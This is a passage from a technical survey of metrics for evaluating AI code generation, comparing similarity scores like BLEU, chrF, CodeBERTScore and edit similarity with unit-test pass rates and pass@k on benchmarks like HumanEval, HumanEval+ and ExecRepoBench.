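One reason is probably that BLEU is badly suited to very short code. If the reference has seven tokens and the completion gets only the middle one wrong, no run of four tokens matches and plain BLEU gives it zero. chrF still gives credit for the six correct tokens, and for part of the wrong one if it shares characters with the correct one. It also doesn't depend on how code is tokenized.

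The figures suggest that this finer scale matters. BLEU showed no clear lead in 427 CoNaLa pairs, compared with only 218 for chrF. Such pairs account for about 70% of the difference between their disagreement totals. So chrF's advantage comes mostly from detecting differences that BLEU misses, and much less from ranking pairs correctly more often when both metrics show a lead.

Averaging causes another problem, which also affects chrF. One CoNaLa task asks for code that joins the strings `'a'`, `'b'` and `'c'`. The baseline model wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which joins nothing and gets the letters wrong, but has a BLEU score of 48. Suppose one model always writes answers like this, while another writes perfect code half the time and code that scores zero the other half. Their averages would be nearly equal, but the second model is clearly more useful.

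### Discounting the code that every program shares

The two real Hearthstone models scored 69 and 75 BLEU, more than twice as high as any model on CoNaLa. Nearly every card class has the same outline, so a model can match many n-grams without getting the card's behaviour right. Ordinary programs have the same problem to a lesser degree, because much code consists of common sequences such as `for i in range(`.

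Eghbali and Pradel (2022) proposed a remedy in *CrystalBLEU*, a version of BLEU that ignores the most common n-grams in a large collection of code. *Out of the BLEU* did not include this metric. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a study of models that write driving-simulation scenarios, follows Eghbali and Pradel's recommendation to ignore the 500 most common n-grams.

Eghbali and Pradel judged metrics by "distinguishability", which is the average score of pairs of programs that do the same thing divided by the average score of pairs that do different things. CrystalBLEU had a higher ratio than BLEU and CodeBLEU. However, *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) repeats an objection that this ratio is easy to inflate. If a metric gives 0.8 to equivalent pairs and 0.4 to the others, the ratio is 2. Squaring every score raises the ratio to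 4 but leaves the pairs in the same order. CrystalBLEU also can't help with `>= 0`, where one token is wrong and the rest of the line really matches.

### Similarity scores and test results on ODEX

Graders can overlook bugs, so it is useful to compare the same metrics with test results. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, made this possible by writing 1,707 tests for 945 questions from CoNaLa and its multilingual counterpart. Their dataset, ODEX, covers 79 Python libraries and questions in four languages. These are some of the results for the English questions, with CodeGen being an open model from another developer:

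| Model | Pass rate % | BLEU | chrF | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 31.9 | 31.3 | 43.1 | 55.4 |
| code-davinci-001 | 33.6 | 30.9 | 43.6 | 56.0 |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.2 | 38.8 | 44.4 | 55.4 |
| CodeGen 2.7B | 35.2 | 18.2 | 35.0 | 54.3 |

From code-davinci-001 to code-davinci-002, the pass rate rose by more than 13 points, but chrF rose by less than one point and METEOR fell slightly. BLEU reflected the improvement better, but it was much worse at comparing different model families. CodeGen had a higher pass rate than code-cushman-001 but a far lower BLEU score.

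The metrics were of little use for judging individual answers. Wang and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of code-davinci-002's passing and failing answers and found almost no difference between the two groups. The other four metrics they tried gave similar results. OpenAI had already reported, in its paper introducing Codex, that incorrect programs can score higher on BLEU than correct ones.

Their examples show how this happens. One task was to double every value in a dictionary. The reference used a single call to `update`, and the model wrote a correct two-line loop, which scored 4.8. In another, the model used `re.match` where only `re.findall` would work. The rest of the code was almost the same as the reference, so this wrong answer scored 92.5. A third answer left out a space at the end of a password string and failed the test, but it scored 100 because BLEU's tokeniser discards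 such spaces.

### Metrics that learn what similar code looks like

The metrics so far can't detect when two differently written pieces of code mean the same thing. CodeBERTScore (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) is designed to do this using CodeBERT, a language model trained on code. CodeBERT turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the code around it. Tokens with similar roles should get similar vectors even if they are spelled differently.

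The metric pairs each token of the completion with the most similar token of the reference and averages these similarities. It then does the same from reference to completion and combines the two averages. Its developers tested it in four programming languages and concluded that it agreed with human preferences better than all earlier metrics, and that higher-scoring code was more likely to work.

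Naik's results are much less favourable to embedding-based scores. Their correlation with passing the tests was only 0.16 across ten models and two sets of short Python problems. On HumanEval, CodeLlama-13B solved 2% of the problems and averaged a CodeBERTScore of 0.71, while StarChat2-15B solved 37% and averaged 0.50.

Naik also reports a strong correlation of 0.72 between the learned metric and "editing effort", and suggests using the metric to estimate that effort. But the study used the term for edit similarity and didn't measure any actual effort, so the result only means that the learned metric largely agrees with a count of changed characters. This gives reason to doubt that the metric captures much more than surface resemblance.

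*MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) compares the code with the task description instead of a reference. One network turns the description into a vector and another turns the code into a vector. The score s is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The networks are trained on code that people have already tested. For working code, the training penalty is 1 − s, which pushes the score up. For failing code, the penalty is any amount by which s exceeds a set threshold, which pushes the score down.

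They also compared several metrics with the CoNaLa grades from *Out of the BLEU* and with test results on HumanEval. The table gives rank correlations, which measure how well two orderings of individual answers agree.

| Metric | CoNaLa graders | HumanEval tests (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| chrF | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| MATCH | 0.72 | 0.67 |

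chrF is far ahead of BLEU on the human grades but only slightly ahead on the tests. That may help explain why it looked so good to Evtikhiev and colleagues and so insensitive on ODEX. It seems to capture what makes a grader find code useful more than whether the code works.

MATCH has the highest correlations in both columns, but the comparison favours it. Ghoummaid and colleagues trained it on graded or tested answers from the same datasets, holding some out for the evaluation, while BLEU and chrF involve no training. On a third dataset, they included CodeScore, another metric trained on test results. When CodeScore received only the code and the description, as MATCH does, its linear correlation with the pass rate was 0.58, against 0.57 for MATCH and 0.30 for CodeBERTScore. The improvement therefore probably comes from learning from test results, regardless of the network's design. The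 researchers acknowledge that it is uncertain how well such a metric works on unfamiliar kinds of code. A more basic obstacle for completion is that a gap in a file often has no description to compare the code with.

### The case for similarity

Evtikhiev and colleagues do not recommend that everyone switch to tests. Someone has to write tests for each new language and type of task, and a small model may pass too few of them for a useful comparison. Tests also score all failures the same. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to remove the `None` values from a dictionary. One answer filters the dictionary but has an extra bracket, and another only lists all the values. Both fail, but a programmer would rather start from the first.

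In a study by Dibia and colleagues, programmers found 42% of the failing solutions at least somewhat useful. Each participant saw twelve HumanEval problems with their tests. Each problem came with the reference solution and a solution from one of five models, unlabeled and in random order. Participants first judged whether the two solutions did the same thing. They were then told which one the model had written, and rated how useful it would be as a starting point and how much work it would take to fix. After the researchers excluded three careless participants, 552 sets of ratings remained, covering 290 solutions.

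Only 2 of the 77 solutions that passed the tests had an average rating below "somewhat useful". Among the failing solutions, those with low edit similarity mostly got low ratings, while those with high similarity got ratings across the whole scale. For example, a model's solution for counting the even and odd digits of a number failed on some inputs because it lacked a call to `abs`, which removes a minus sign. Its edit similarity was 0.93, and programmers considered it useful.

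This is the best argument for similarity metrics: a completion close to a working solution should need little fixing. Dibia and colleagues turned the argument into a combined score:

combined score = min(1, pass + edit similarity)

Here "pass" is 1 if the solution passes the tests and 0 if it fails. A passing solution gets full marks however it is written, and a failing one gets its edit similarity as partial credit. The combined score correlated at 0.70 with perceived value, compared with about 0.61 for the tests alone, 0.48 for edit similarity and 0.36 for BLEU.

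The 42% figure does not describe ordinary suggestions. The researchers deliberately chose many problems on which tests and edit similarity disagreed, including some where a failing solution closely resembled the reference. They also asked participants how hard it would be to turn the code into a correct solution "similar to" the human one, which favours similarity. Unlike a developer in an editor, participants were shown a correct solution.

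That help matters most for small bugs, which are easy to miss. On the running example, the combined score is 1 for the `filter` version and 0.97 for the version with the `>= 0` bug, so a model that always made this mistake would score nearly perfectly. Dibia and colleagues recommend looking at the two scores separately when diagnosing a model's faults.

They also defend edit similarity as a substitute when there are no good tests or running unknown code would be unsafe. They expect few correct solutions to look very different from the reference, because programmers prefer familiar ways of writing things and models learn from their code. The loop that scored 4.8 on ODEX is a counterexample, and the InCoder results suggest that differences in wording are common once a gap is longer than a line. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (2024), a critical review, calls *Out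 of the BLEU* perhaps the first systematic study of whether these metrics suit code, and reports that most evaluations of code generation since then have used tests.

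## HumanEval: many samples per problem, checked by unit tests

HumanEval, the set of short Python problems used for several of the results above, did much to make unit tests the usual way to score generated code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced it together with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on Python files from GitHub. The paper also popularised pass@k, a score that uses many samples per problem.

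Each of the 164 problems comes with a reference solution and unit tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex was trained on a large part of GitHub, where people post solutions to published exercises. For example, more than ten public projects contained answers to problems from the competition site Codeforces.

Codex receives a function's first line and description and writes the body. It tends to keep writing more functions, so the researchers stop it when it begins a new line with `def`, `class` or a few similar markers. They then run the result in a sandbox, which keeps harmful code away from the host machine and the network. A completion counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem.

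Chen and colleagues chose tests partly because developers themselves rely on them when they decide whether to accept new code.

### Wrong programs with high BLEU scores

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also tested how well BLEU, the word-overlap score described earlier, separates working programs from broken ones. It scored all the samples from the largest Codex model against the reference solutions, then plotted separate score curves for correct and incorrect programs on four randomly chosen problems. The curves overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

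Overly strict tests are an unlikely explanation, because a program fails only if it behaves differently from the reference on at least one input. A correct program written in an unusual way would pass. But four plots are too few to show how often the problem occurs, and the paper gives no overall rate. The later ODEX results, with different problems and a newer model, make it much more likely that the overlap is general.

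### Deriving pass@k

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled completions passes all the tests. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw k samples and see whether any passes. For a single problem this gives either 0 or 1, so the result depends a lot on luck.

Chen and colleagues instead draw more samples than they need, n = 200 per problem, and count the number c that pass. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one that passes.

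There are C(n, k) ways to choose k samples from n. A group without any success has to come entirely from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. Therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If fewer than k samples fail, every group contains a success and the result is 1. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model writes five completions for `positives`. The `filter` version and the loop pass, and three others fail because they keep zero. Then n = 5 and c = 2. For k = 3 there are C(5, 3) = 10 possible groups, and only C(3, 3) = 1 of them consists entirely of failures:

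pass@3 = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9

Drawing the samples one at a time gives the same answer. The first is a failure with probability 3/5, the second with probability 2/4 because one failure is already gone, and the third with probability 1/3. Their product is 1/10.

A tempting shortcut is to take the observed pass rate, c/n, and calculate the chance that k attempts at that rate all fail:

1 − (1 − c/n)^k = 1 − (3/5)³ = 0.784

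This amounts to putting each sample back before drawing the next, so the same failure can turn up three times.

It isn't obvious from this one case that 0.9 is the better estimate. If the model's true chance of passing were exactly 0.4, three new samples would include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, which matches the shortcut's result. But the evaluator doesn't know the true chance, and another set of five samples might contain one success or four. The table shows what each formula would give for every possible number of successes, assuming a true chance of 0.4.

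| Successes among five samples | How often this happens | pass@3 formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25.9% | 0.600 | 0.488 |
| 2 | 34.6% | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 1 | 0.936 |
| 4 | 7.7% | 1 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.784 | 0.700 |

The pass@3 formula gives an unbiased estimate, which means it is too high in some runs and too low in others but correct on average. Any three of the five samples are three independent attempts, so averaging over all groups of three introduces no bias.

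The shortcut averages 0.70, which is too low. One success too few lowers the estimate from 0.784 to 0.488, but one too many raises it only to 0.936, so the errors don't cancel. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k. A laboratory using the shortcut could therefore raise its score just by drawing more samples from the same model.

### From one sample to a hundred

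The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems at k = 1, 46.8% at k = 10 and 72.3% at k = 100 (70.2% in the paper's abstract). GPT-J, an open model half that size, solved 11.6% at k = 1 and 27.7% at k = 100. GPT-3 solved none of the problems with one sample.

These numbers are now out of date. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa et al., 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, itself no longer a leading model, solved 89.6% of problems at the first attempt on a version of the benchmark with far stricter tests.

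The rise from k = 1 to k = 100 is large, but much smaller than it would be if all problems were equally hard. If Codex had a 28.8% chance on each of them, ten samples would solve about 97%, not 47%. Most of the gain comes from problems that Codex solves only occasionally. The paper prints three problems along with the chance that a single sample passes, from which the other columns follow:

| Problem | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
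|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number in a list | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum the odd numbers at even positions | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Undo a shift of letters in groups of three | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

On the third problem, Codex fails 199 times out of 200 but still scores 0.39 at k = 100. That score is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the model can ever produce the answer and there are tests to pick it out, but it is a poor guide to what a developer would see.

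### Sampling when there are no tests

Most completion datasets have no tests, so a researcher might keep HumanEval's sampling but replace the tests with exact match, drawing k completions and counting a hit if any of them is identical to the reference. This seems to address the weakness of exact match, since several tries give a model more chances to produce the reference wording.

Suppose that for every gap, 70% of a model's samples are acceptable and 20% match the reference. The any-hit score with k samples is then 1 − 0.8^k.

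| | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one sample matches the reference | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| At least one sample is acceptable | 0.70 | 0.998 | nearly 1 |
| Average share of acceptable samples | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The any-hit score is close to 0.70 at k = 5 only by coincidence. Taking five samples does not correct for the strictness of exact match, because the score rises to 0.74 at k = 6 and keeps rising towards 1 with more samples, even though the model's completions are no better.

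The calculation doesn't use the 70% figure. A model with only 25% acceptable samples would have the same any-hit scores if 20% of all its samples also matched. A model with 95% acceptable samples but only 5% matching would score 0.40 at k = 10, far below both. Differences in wording still distort the ranking, as they do with a single sample.

Any-hit scoring can also overstate the share of samples that are acceptable, which exact match does not do. Here it gives 0.89 when only 70% of the samples are acceptable. The score is still a lower bound on the chance that at least one of the ten samples is acceptable, but most people want to know the share of acceptable samples.

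More sampling also doesn't help if the model never uses the reference's wording. A model that always writes `filter` will still score 0 on `positives` at k = 1,000. Suppose a model matches the reference a third of the time on 60% of the gaps and never on the rest. Its average at k = 1 is again 0.20, but its any-hit score can't rise above 0.60 with any number of samples.

### Ten candidates from TeCo

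*Learning Deep Semantics for Test Completion* (Nie, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of this kind for TeCo, a model that completes Java tests. TeCo predicts the next statement in a test from the code being tested and the statements written so far. Its first prediction matched the programmer's statement in 17.6% of cases, and at least one of its top ten matched in 27.2%.

If the ten candidates had been independent samples, each with the same 17.6% chance on every statement, the second figure would have been about 86%. One reason for the difference is that some statements are much easier to predict than others. Another is that TeCo uses beam search instead of random sampling. Beam search builds up several candidates at once and keeps the ten most probable at each step, so many of them may differ only slightly.

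The researchers acknowledge that the recorded statement may not be the only correct one, so they also ran the completions wherever the original statement could be run. These are the results for TeCo and two models that work from the source text alone:

| Model | First choice matches % | Any of ten matches % | First choice runs % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 13.0 | 24.0 | 15.1 |
| CodeT5 | 14.4 | 25.4 | 17.6 |
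| TeCo | 19.0 | 28.4 | 28.6 |

Top-ten accuracy is not a good estimate of how often the first choice works. The last two columns are almost the same for TeCo, but in the other rows top-ten accuracy is about eight or nine points higher than the share that runs. Even that share is generous, because a statement can run without errors and test nothing useful.

Top-ten accuracy can also reverse a ranking. Assertions are the statements in a test that check a result. Among those that could be run, TeCo's first choice matched 17.4% of the time and CodeGPT's 10.4%, and TeCo's first choice ran almost twice as often as CodeGPT's. But CodeGPT was slightly ahead on top-ten accuracy, 28.2% to 27.4%.

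Nie and colleagues justify the top-ten score with the case where a developer sees all ten predictions and picks one. That score is sensible for a tool that shows a menu, but for a tool that inserts a single grey suggestion, the relevant score is in the first column.

### The price of more samples

One drawback is that the researcher must generate and run 32,800 programs for a single HumanEval score, at 200 samples for each of 164 problems.

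Choosing the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, is another difficulty. Raising it makes the samples more varied but also adds mistakes. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, where variety helps because only one of the hundred samples has to pass.

The pass@1 and pass@100 that a paper reports for the same model may come from two different temperatures, and a tool that runs at one temperature may not achieve both scores. Comparisons are even harder when a model's temperature can't be changed. Jadhav and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3-mini accepts only a temperature of 1, so they had to test it at 1 and their other models at 0.

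The most serious limitation, which Chen and colleagues also point out, is that a developer usually sees one suggestion. An autocomplete tool has no tests for code the user is still writing, and a hundred alternatives would overwhelm the user. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at how much of the benefit of drawing many samples remains if the tool has to choose one without tests.

Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem and the unit tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, instead of using the tests, raised the score from 37.7% to 44.5%. That gain is about a sixth of the gain from choosing with the tests. Choosing by total log-probability could be slightly worse than choosing at random, probably because each extra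 token lowers a sample's total.

TeCo instead compiles and runs the ten candidates and moves those that work to the top. On the statements that could be run, this raised the share of first choices that ran successfully from 19.5% to 28.6%, and exact match from 16.0% to 19.0%. The first gain is partly built in, because the same check is used to rank the candidates and to grade them. The exact-match gain is independent evidence that the better candidate was often already on the list.

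### Averaging and taking the best

Even when a tool shows only one completion, averaging the results of several samples is useful because it estimates the same quantity as a single sample with less noise. In the example where 20% of samples match the reference, the expected average is 20% for either one sample or ten. Taking the best of ten instead estimates how often at least one of ten samples matches.

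A third option is to require that all k samples succeed, which papers write as pass^k:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If two of five samples pass, the average is 0.4. The chance that at least one of two randomly chosen samples passes is 0.7, and the chance that both pass is 0.1.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, calculated all three for coding agents, which search a project, edit files and run commands by themselves. The agents tried to fix 500 reported problems in real software, ten times each. For two of them the results were:

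| Agent | All five succeed % | Average % | At least one of five succeeds % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 15.5 | 34.4 | 52.9 |
| Devstral-2 | 49.1 | 63.5 | 76.2 |

For DeepSWE-preview, the highest figure is more than three times the lowest, even though both come from the same runs. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, likewise found that scores fell by a factor of two to three when success was required in all three attempts rather than at least one.

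Bjarnason and colleagues also measured how much scores vary by chance alone. Across their set-ups, the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, so an improvement of two or three points, measured with one run per system, could be luck. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, partly because the hardware and software that serve a model introduce small numerical differences. An agent's long chain of decisions can magnify these differences, so one-line completions may well vary less, but checking that requires repeated runs.

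### Criticism of pass@k in 2026

*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) criticizes evaluations that misuse the pass@k formula by entering the number of unit tests in place of the number of samples. For example, a program that passes 4 of 10 tests and one that passes 2 of 5 are both wrong, and both pass 40% of their tests. With k = 5, the misused formula gives 0.976 for the first and 1.000 for the second.

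The error is real, but it is unclear how common it is. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to current practice in general, but the faulty code they analyse belongs to their own benchmark, and most of their data is simulated.

They also object that an engineer runs a coding agent once and needs that run to work, rather than running it fifty times and keeping the best result. Their proposed replacement, "reliability@k", meets this objection only at k = 1. It is the original pass@k formula applied to complete attempts, so at k = 5 it still counts one success in five as a pass. An agent that succeeds in one of eight attempts has a 12.5% chance of working the first time, but its reliability@5 is 62.5%.

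Other researchers doubt that a large k is useful for comparing models. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that with too many attempts, flawed reasoning can reach a correct answer by chance, and recommends keeping k between 2 and 32.

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) found in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that differences can disappear well within that range. They trained a small model on school mathematics in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitating its own shortest correct answers. The two versions scored 63.4% and 57.1% at k = 1, but 91.4% and 91.0% at k = 8. On harder problems, where neither version came close to a perfect score, the difference was clear at k = 1 and k = 2 but uncertain from k = 4 onwards. Each test set had only 100 problems, so they could have missed a real difference of two or three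 points at the larger values of k.

Their main objection is that researchers read a high pass@k as a sign that a model can solve a problem in many ways, when pass@k for a single problem depends only on the chance that one sample is correct. A model that always writes `positives` with `filter` and a model that alternates between `filter` and a loop have the same pass@k at every k. In the experiment, the correct answers from the version with the higher pass@1 were about 15% less varied in their wording, and pass@32 did not reflect this difference.

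Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) also make a statistical argument for the plain average in *Don't Pass@k*. They ranked eleven models on competition mathematics and counted how many attempts per problem each scoring method needed before the ranking settled. The average needed about 27 on one contest and 44 on another, while the pass@k scores needed about 49 and 70. The comparison is biased towards the average, because the "settled" ranking was the ranking by average after 80 attempts. A model that is ahead at k = 8 need not be ahead at k = 1, so some of what they count as instability may be a real difference between what pass@k and the average measure.

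### HumanEval+: the same problems with more tests

Pass rates depend on the tests, and HumanEval's tests covered too little. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that should return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted the elements but then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order. The solution still passed all of HumanEval's tests for that problem.

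They built a tool called EvalPlus to add tests automatically, in three steps:

1. They showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs and asked for difficult new ones. This produced about 30 inputs per problem.
2. A program made many more by changing these slightly according to their type. It raises or lowers a number by one, for instance, and removes, repeats or replaces an item in a list.
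3. They ran the reference solution on each input and used its output as the expected answer.

On `positives`, the second step could turn the input `[1, -2]` into `[0, -2]`, which would expose the `>= 0` bug. Some changes produce inputs that a function was not meant to handle, such as a negative length, so the researchers wrote input conditions for 83 of the problems and discarded inputs that violated them.

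The result, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, compared with 9.6 in the original by their count. They tested 26 models on both versions. These are some of the scores when each model gave its single most probable answer:

| Model | HumanEval % | HumanEval+ % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |
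| StarCoder | 34.1 | 29.3 |

GPT-4's score fell by 12 percentage points, so about one in seven of its "correct" solutions was wrong. The paper's headline figures are the largest falls at k = 1 (19.3%) and k = 100 (28.9%), measured relative to the original score rather than in percentage points.

Weak tests can inflate scores more at a large k, because a problem counts as solved if even one wrong program passes. If a model never solves a problem correctly but 2% of its samples pass anyway, the chance of false credit is 2% at k = 1 and 87% at k = 100.

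The researchers also report that better tests changed the ranking. ChatGPT was level with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ahead of Phind-CodeLlama on the original tests, but on the new ones it solved only two fewer of the 164 problems than WizardCoder and six fewer than Phind.

The random-sampling results don't support the change in ranking either. At k = 1, Phind ranked first, ChatGPT second and WizardCoder third on both versions of the benchmark. At k = 100, the extra tests moved ChatGPT the other way, from just behind WizardCoder to just ahead of it. The paper reports two other reversals, both between small models, and in each the new leader is ahead by a single problem. The new tests clearly lowered the scores, but there is much less evidence that they changed how the models rank.

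While writing the new tests, Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One function that checks dates rejected 31 December 1999 because it lacked a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests caught the error. Code that exactly matches the reference can therefore still be wrong, even for short, hand-written problems.

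Liu and colleagues drew 200 samples at each of four temperatures for most models, which gives 131,200 programs per model. Running each program on every test would take about 100 million checks, so they selected a small set of tests that still catches nearly all the errors, including those in wrong programs from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% with 16 tests per problem, close to its 76.2% with 764, although finding the smaller set required the large collection first.

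Researchers still use HumanEval+ in 2026, but the score also depends on how the prompt is worded. Jadhav and colleagues gave five OpenAI models the same problems with 27 variations of the prompt, such as asking for the code in a particular format or adding that the matter was urgent. GPT-4o's score ranged from 75.0% to 87.8%, a wider gap than the 12-point drop in GPT-4's score under the stricter tests.

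## ExecRepoBench: running a repository's own tests on a completion

Each HumanEval problem is a single function that runs on its own. Code in a real project is harder to run because it may depend on other files, installed libraries and a particular version of the language. For *ExecRepoBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set up 50 actively maintained Python repositories (complete sets of project files) so that their code could be run. Annotators collected or wrote tests for each project and kept only projects whose tests all passed in under two minutes. The researchers then cut 1,164 gaps into the code.

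Most of the gaps follow the grammar of the code: 407 are expressions, 266 are statements and 377 are functions, where the gap may be the body or the signature. The other 114 are in random places, including 34 single lines. The gaps are short, averaging 9 tokens for statements and 33 for functions. To reduce the chance that models had already seen the code, the researchers removed anything that shared a run of 20 words with CrossCodeEval or with The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code.

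### One item from gap to test run

The paper illustrates the task with a small bank-account module. The missing code is a method for withdrawing money, shortened here:

```python
def withdraw(self, amount):
    if 0 < amount <= self.balance:
        self.balance -= amount
        A.sync()
```

An item like this goes through four steps:

1. A parser turns the file into a syntax tree. The researchers pick one branch of the tree, here the `withdraw` method, and cut out its text, which becomes the reference.
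2. They sort the project's other files by relevance to the current one and include as much as the model's input allows. In this case, the model needs `A.py`, which contains the function `sync` that updates the database.
3. The model writes one completion, choosing the most probable token each time.
4. A program puts the completion between the prefix and suffix and runs the tests. The completion passes if all of them pass.

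What a pass means depends on the tests. A test that deposits 100, withdraws 30 and expects a balance of 70 would catch a wrong subtraction but probably not a missing call to `A.sync()`. If no test calls `withdraw`, an empty `withdraw` method will pass.

### Where edit similarity and the tests disagree

The results table lists 33 models. These are some of them, with edit similarity on a scale from 0 to 100:

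| Model | Edit similarity, all gaps | Pass %, all gaps | Edit similarity, single lines | Single lines passed (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 45.7 | 32.8 | 52.0 | 22 |
| StarCoder-7B | 30.3 | 33.8 | 30.5 | 16 |
| Code-Llama-70B | 10.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 13 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 8.5 | 22.8 | 5.6 | 14 |
| Granite-Coder-8B | 1.9 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-C | 72.1 | 44.2 | 68.0 | 14 |

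DeepSeek-Coder-33B scored 15 points higher than StarCoder-7B on edit similarity, but StarCoder-7B passed the tests on about 12 more of the 1,164 gaps. Its lead on the tests is small enough to be chance, so they show no clear difference between the two models.

On single-line completions, Granite-Coder-8B passed the tests for 20 of the 34 lines (58.8%) with an edit similarity of 0.0. Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-C, which the researchers trained for this kind of task, had the highest edit similarity of all the models but passed only 14.

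Yang and colleagues cite Granite-Coder-8B as evidence that text comparisons such as edit similarity are inherently flawed and that a correct evaluation has to run the code. But edit similarity and the test-based score agree more than this example suggests, with a correlation of about 0.83 across all 33 models, or about 0.70 without the researchers' own model.

### Do the tests reach the gaps?

An average edit similarity of 0.0 is suspicious, because even unrelated lines of Python usually share some characters. The `filter` version of `positives` looks little like its reference but still scored 0.38, or 38 on this scale. An empty completion scores exactly 0, because every character of the reference has to be inserted. A very long completion could also round down to 0.0, but only if it were about 2,000 times as long as the reference.

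So Granite-Coder-8B may have written nothing in most of these gaps and passed because the tests never used the missing line. The scoring script may instead have lost the model's output before comparing it with the reference, in which case the script is at fault, not edit similarity. The figures may also be wrong. The rows for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Granite-Coder-3B are identical in all 14 numbers, almost certainly because of a copying mistake.

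The other models give better evidence that many gaps are untested. Seventeen of the 33 average an edit similarity of 10.5 or less. These 17 range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, yet 15 of them pass between 19.8% and 24.9% of the gaps. Code-Llama improves by only 2.2 points from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. If the tests were checking these completions, a model ten times larger should have a clearer advantage.

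The low similarity is probably due to models that keep writing past the end of the gap. Code-Llama-7B scores 3.7 on random spans (7 tokens on average), 6.8 on single lines (15 tokens) and 17.2 on runs of lines (40 tokens). Edit similarity can't be higher than the shorter text's length as a percentage of the longer text's. A model that wrote about 200 tokens into every gap would therefore score at most about 3.5, 7.5 and 20, which is close to the actual scores.

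Putting 200 tokens into a 7-token gap usually breaks the program. Unless the researchers trimmed the completions before running them, which the paper doesn't mention, many of these passes probably come from code that no test runs. Even in untested code, a completion can fail by introducing a syntax error, because Python then won't load the file. Omitting a line often leaves the file valid, so an empty completion can be safer than an overlong one. This would explain why Granite-Coder-8B did better than the other 16 low-similarity models. The explanation is less convincing for the 407 expressions, where an empty gap often causes a syntax error. Granite-Coder-8B passed 36.6% of those, so either some of its answers were not empty or the tests never load many of the files.

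Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Codev-Bench*, guarded against this problem when they built a similar benchmark from ten Python repositories. They recorded which functions ran during each test, deleted a piece of that code and ran the test again. They kept the piece as a gap only if the test then failed. Four models appear in both studies:

| Model | Codev-Bench, whole blocks: pass % | ExecRepoBench: pass % |
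|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 1.3 | 21.7 |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 39.1 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.1 | 29.7 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 53.9 | 27.1 |

Pan and colleagues found that StarCoder2-7B often failed to stop at the right place, and it passes almost nothing where the tests depend on the gap. The two benchmarks use different projects and prompts, so the columns are not directly comparable. But a difference in difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why the weakest model scores 20 points higher on ExecRepoBench while the other three score lower. Gaps that the tests don't check would explain the higher score but not the lower ones, so ExecRepoBench must also contain many gaps that are harder to fill.

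If a share u of the gaps is untested and any completion passes there, then:

pass rate = u + (1 − u) × pass rate on the tested gaps

Suppose u is 20%, roughly where the weaker models' scores cluster. Code-Llama-70B's score of 24.9% would then mean that it passed 6% of the tested gaps, and Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-C's 44.2% would mean that it passed 30%. Qwen's pass rate on tested gaps would be five times Code-Llama's, although its published score is less than twice as high. The models' order would stay the same, because they all fill the same gaps.

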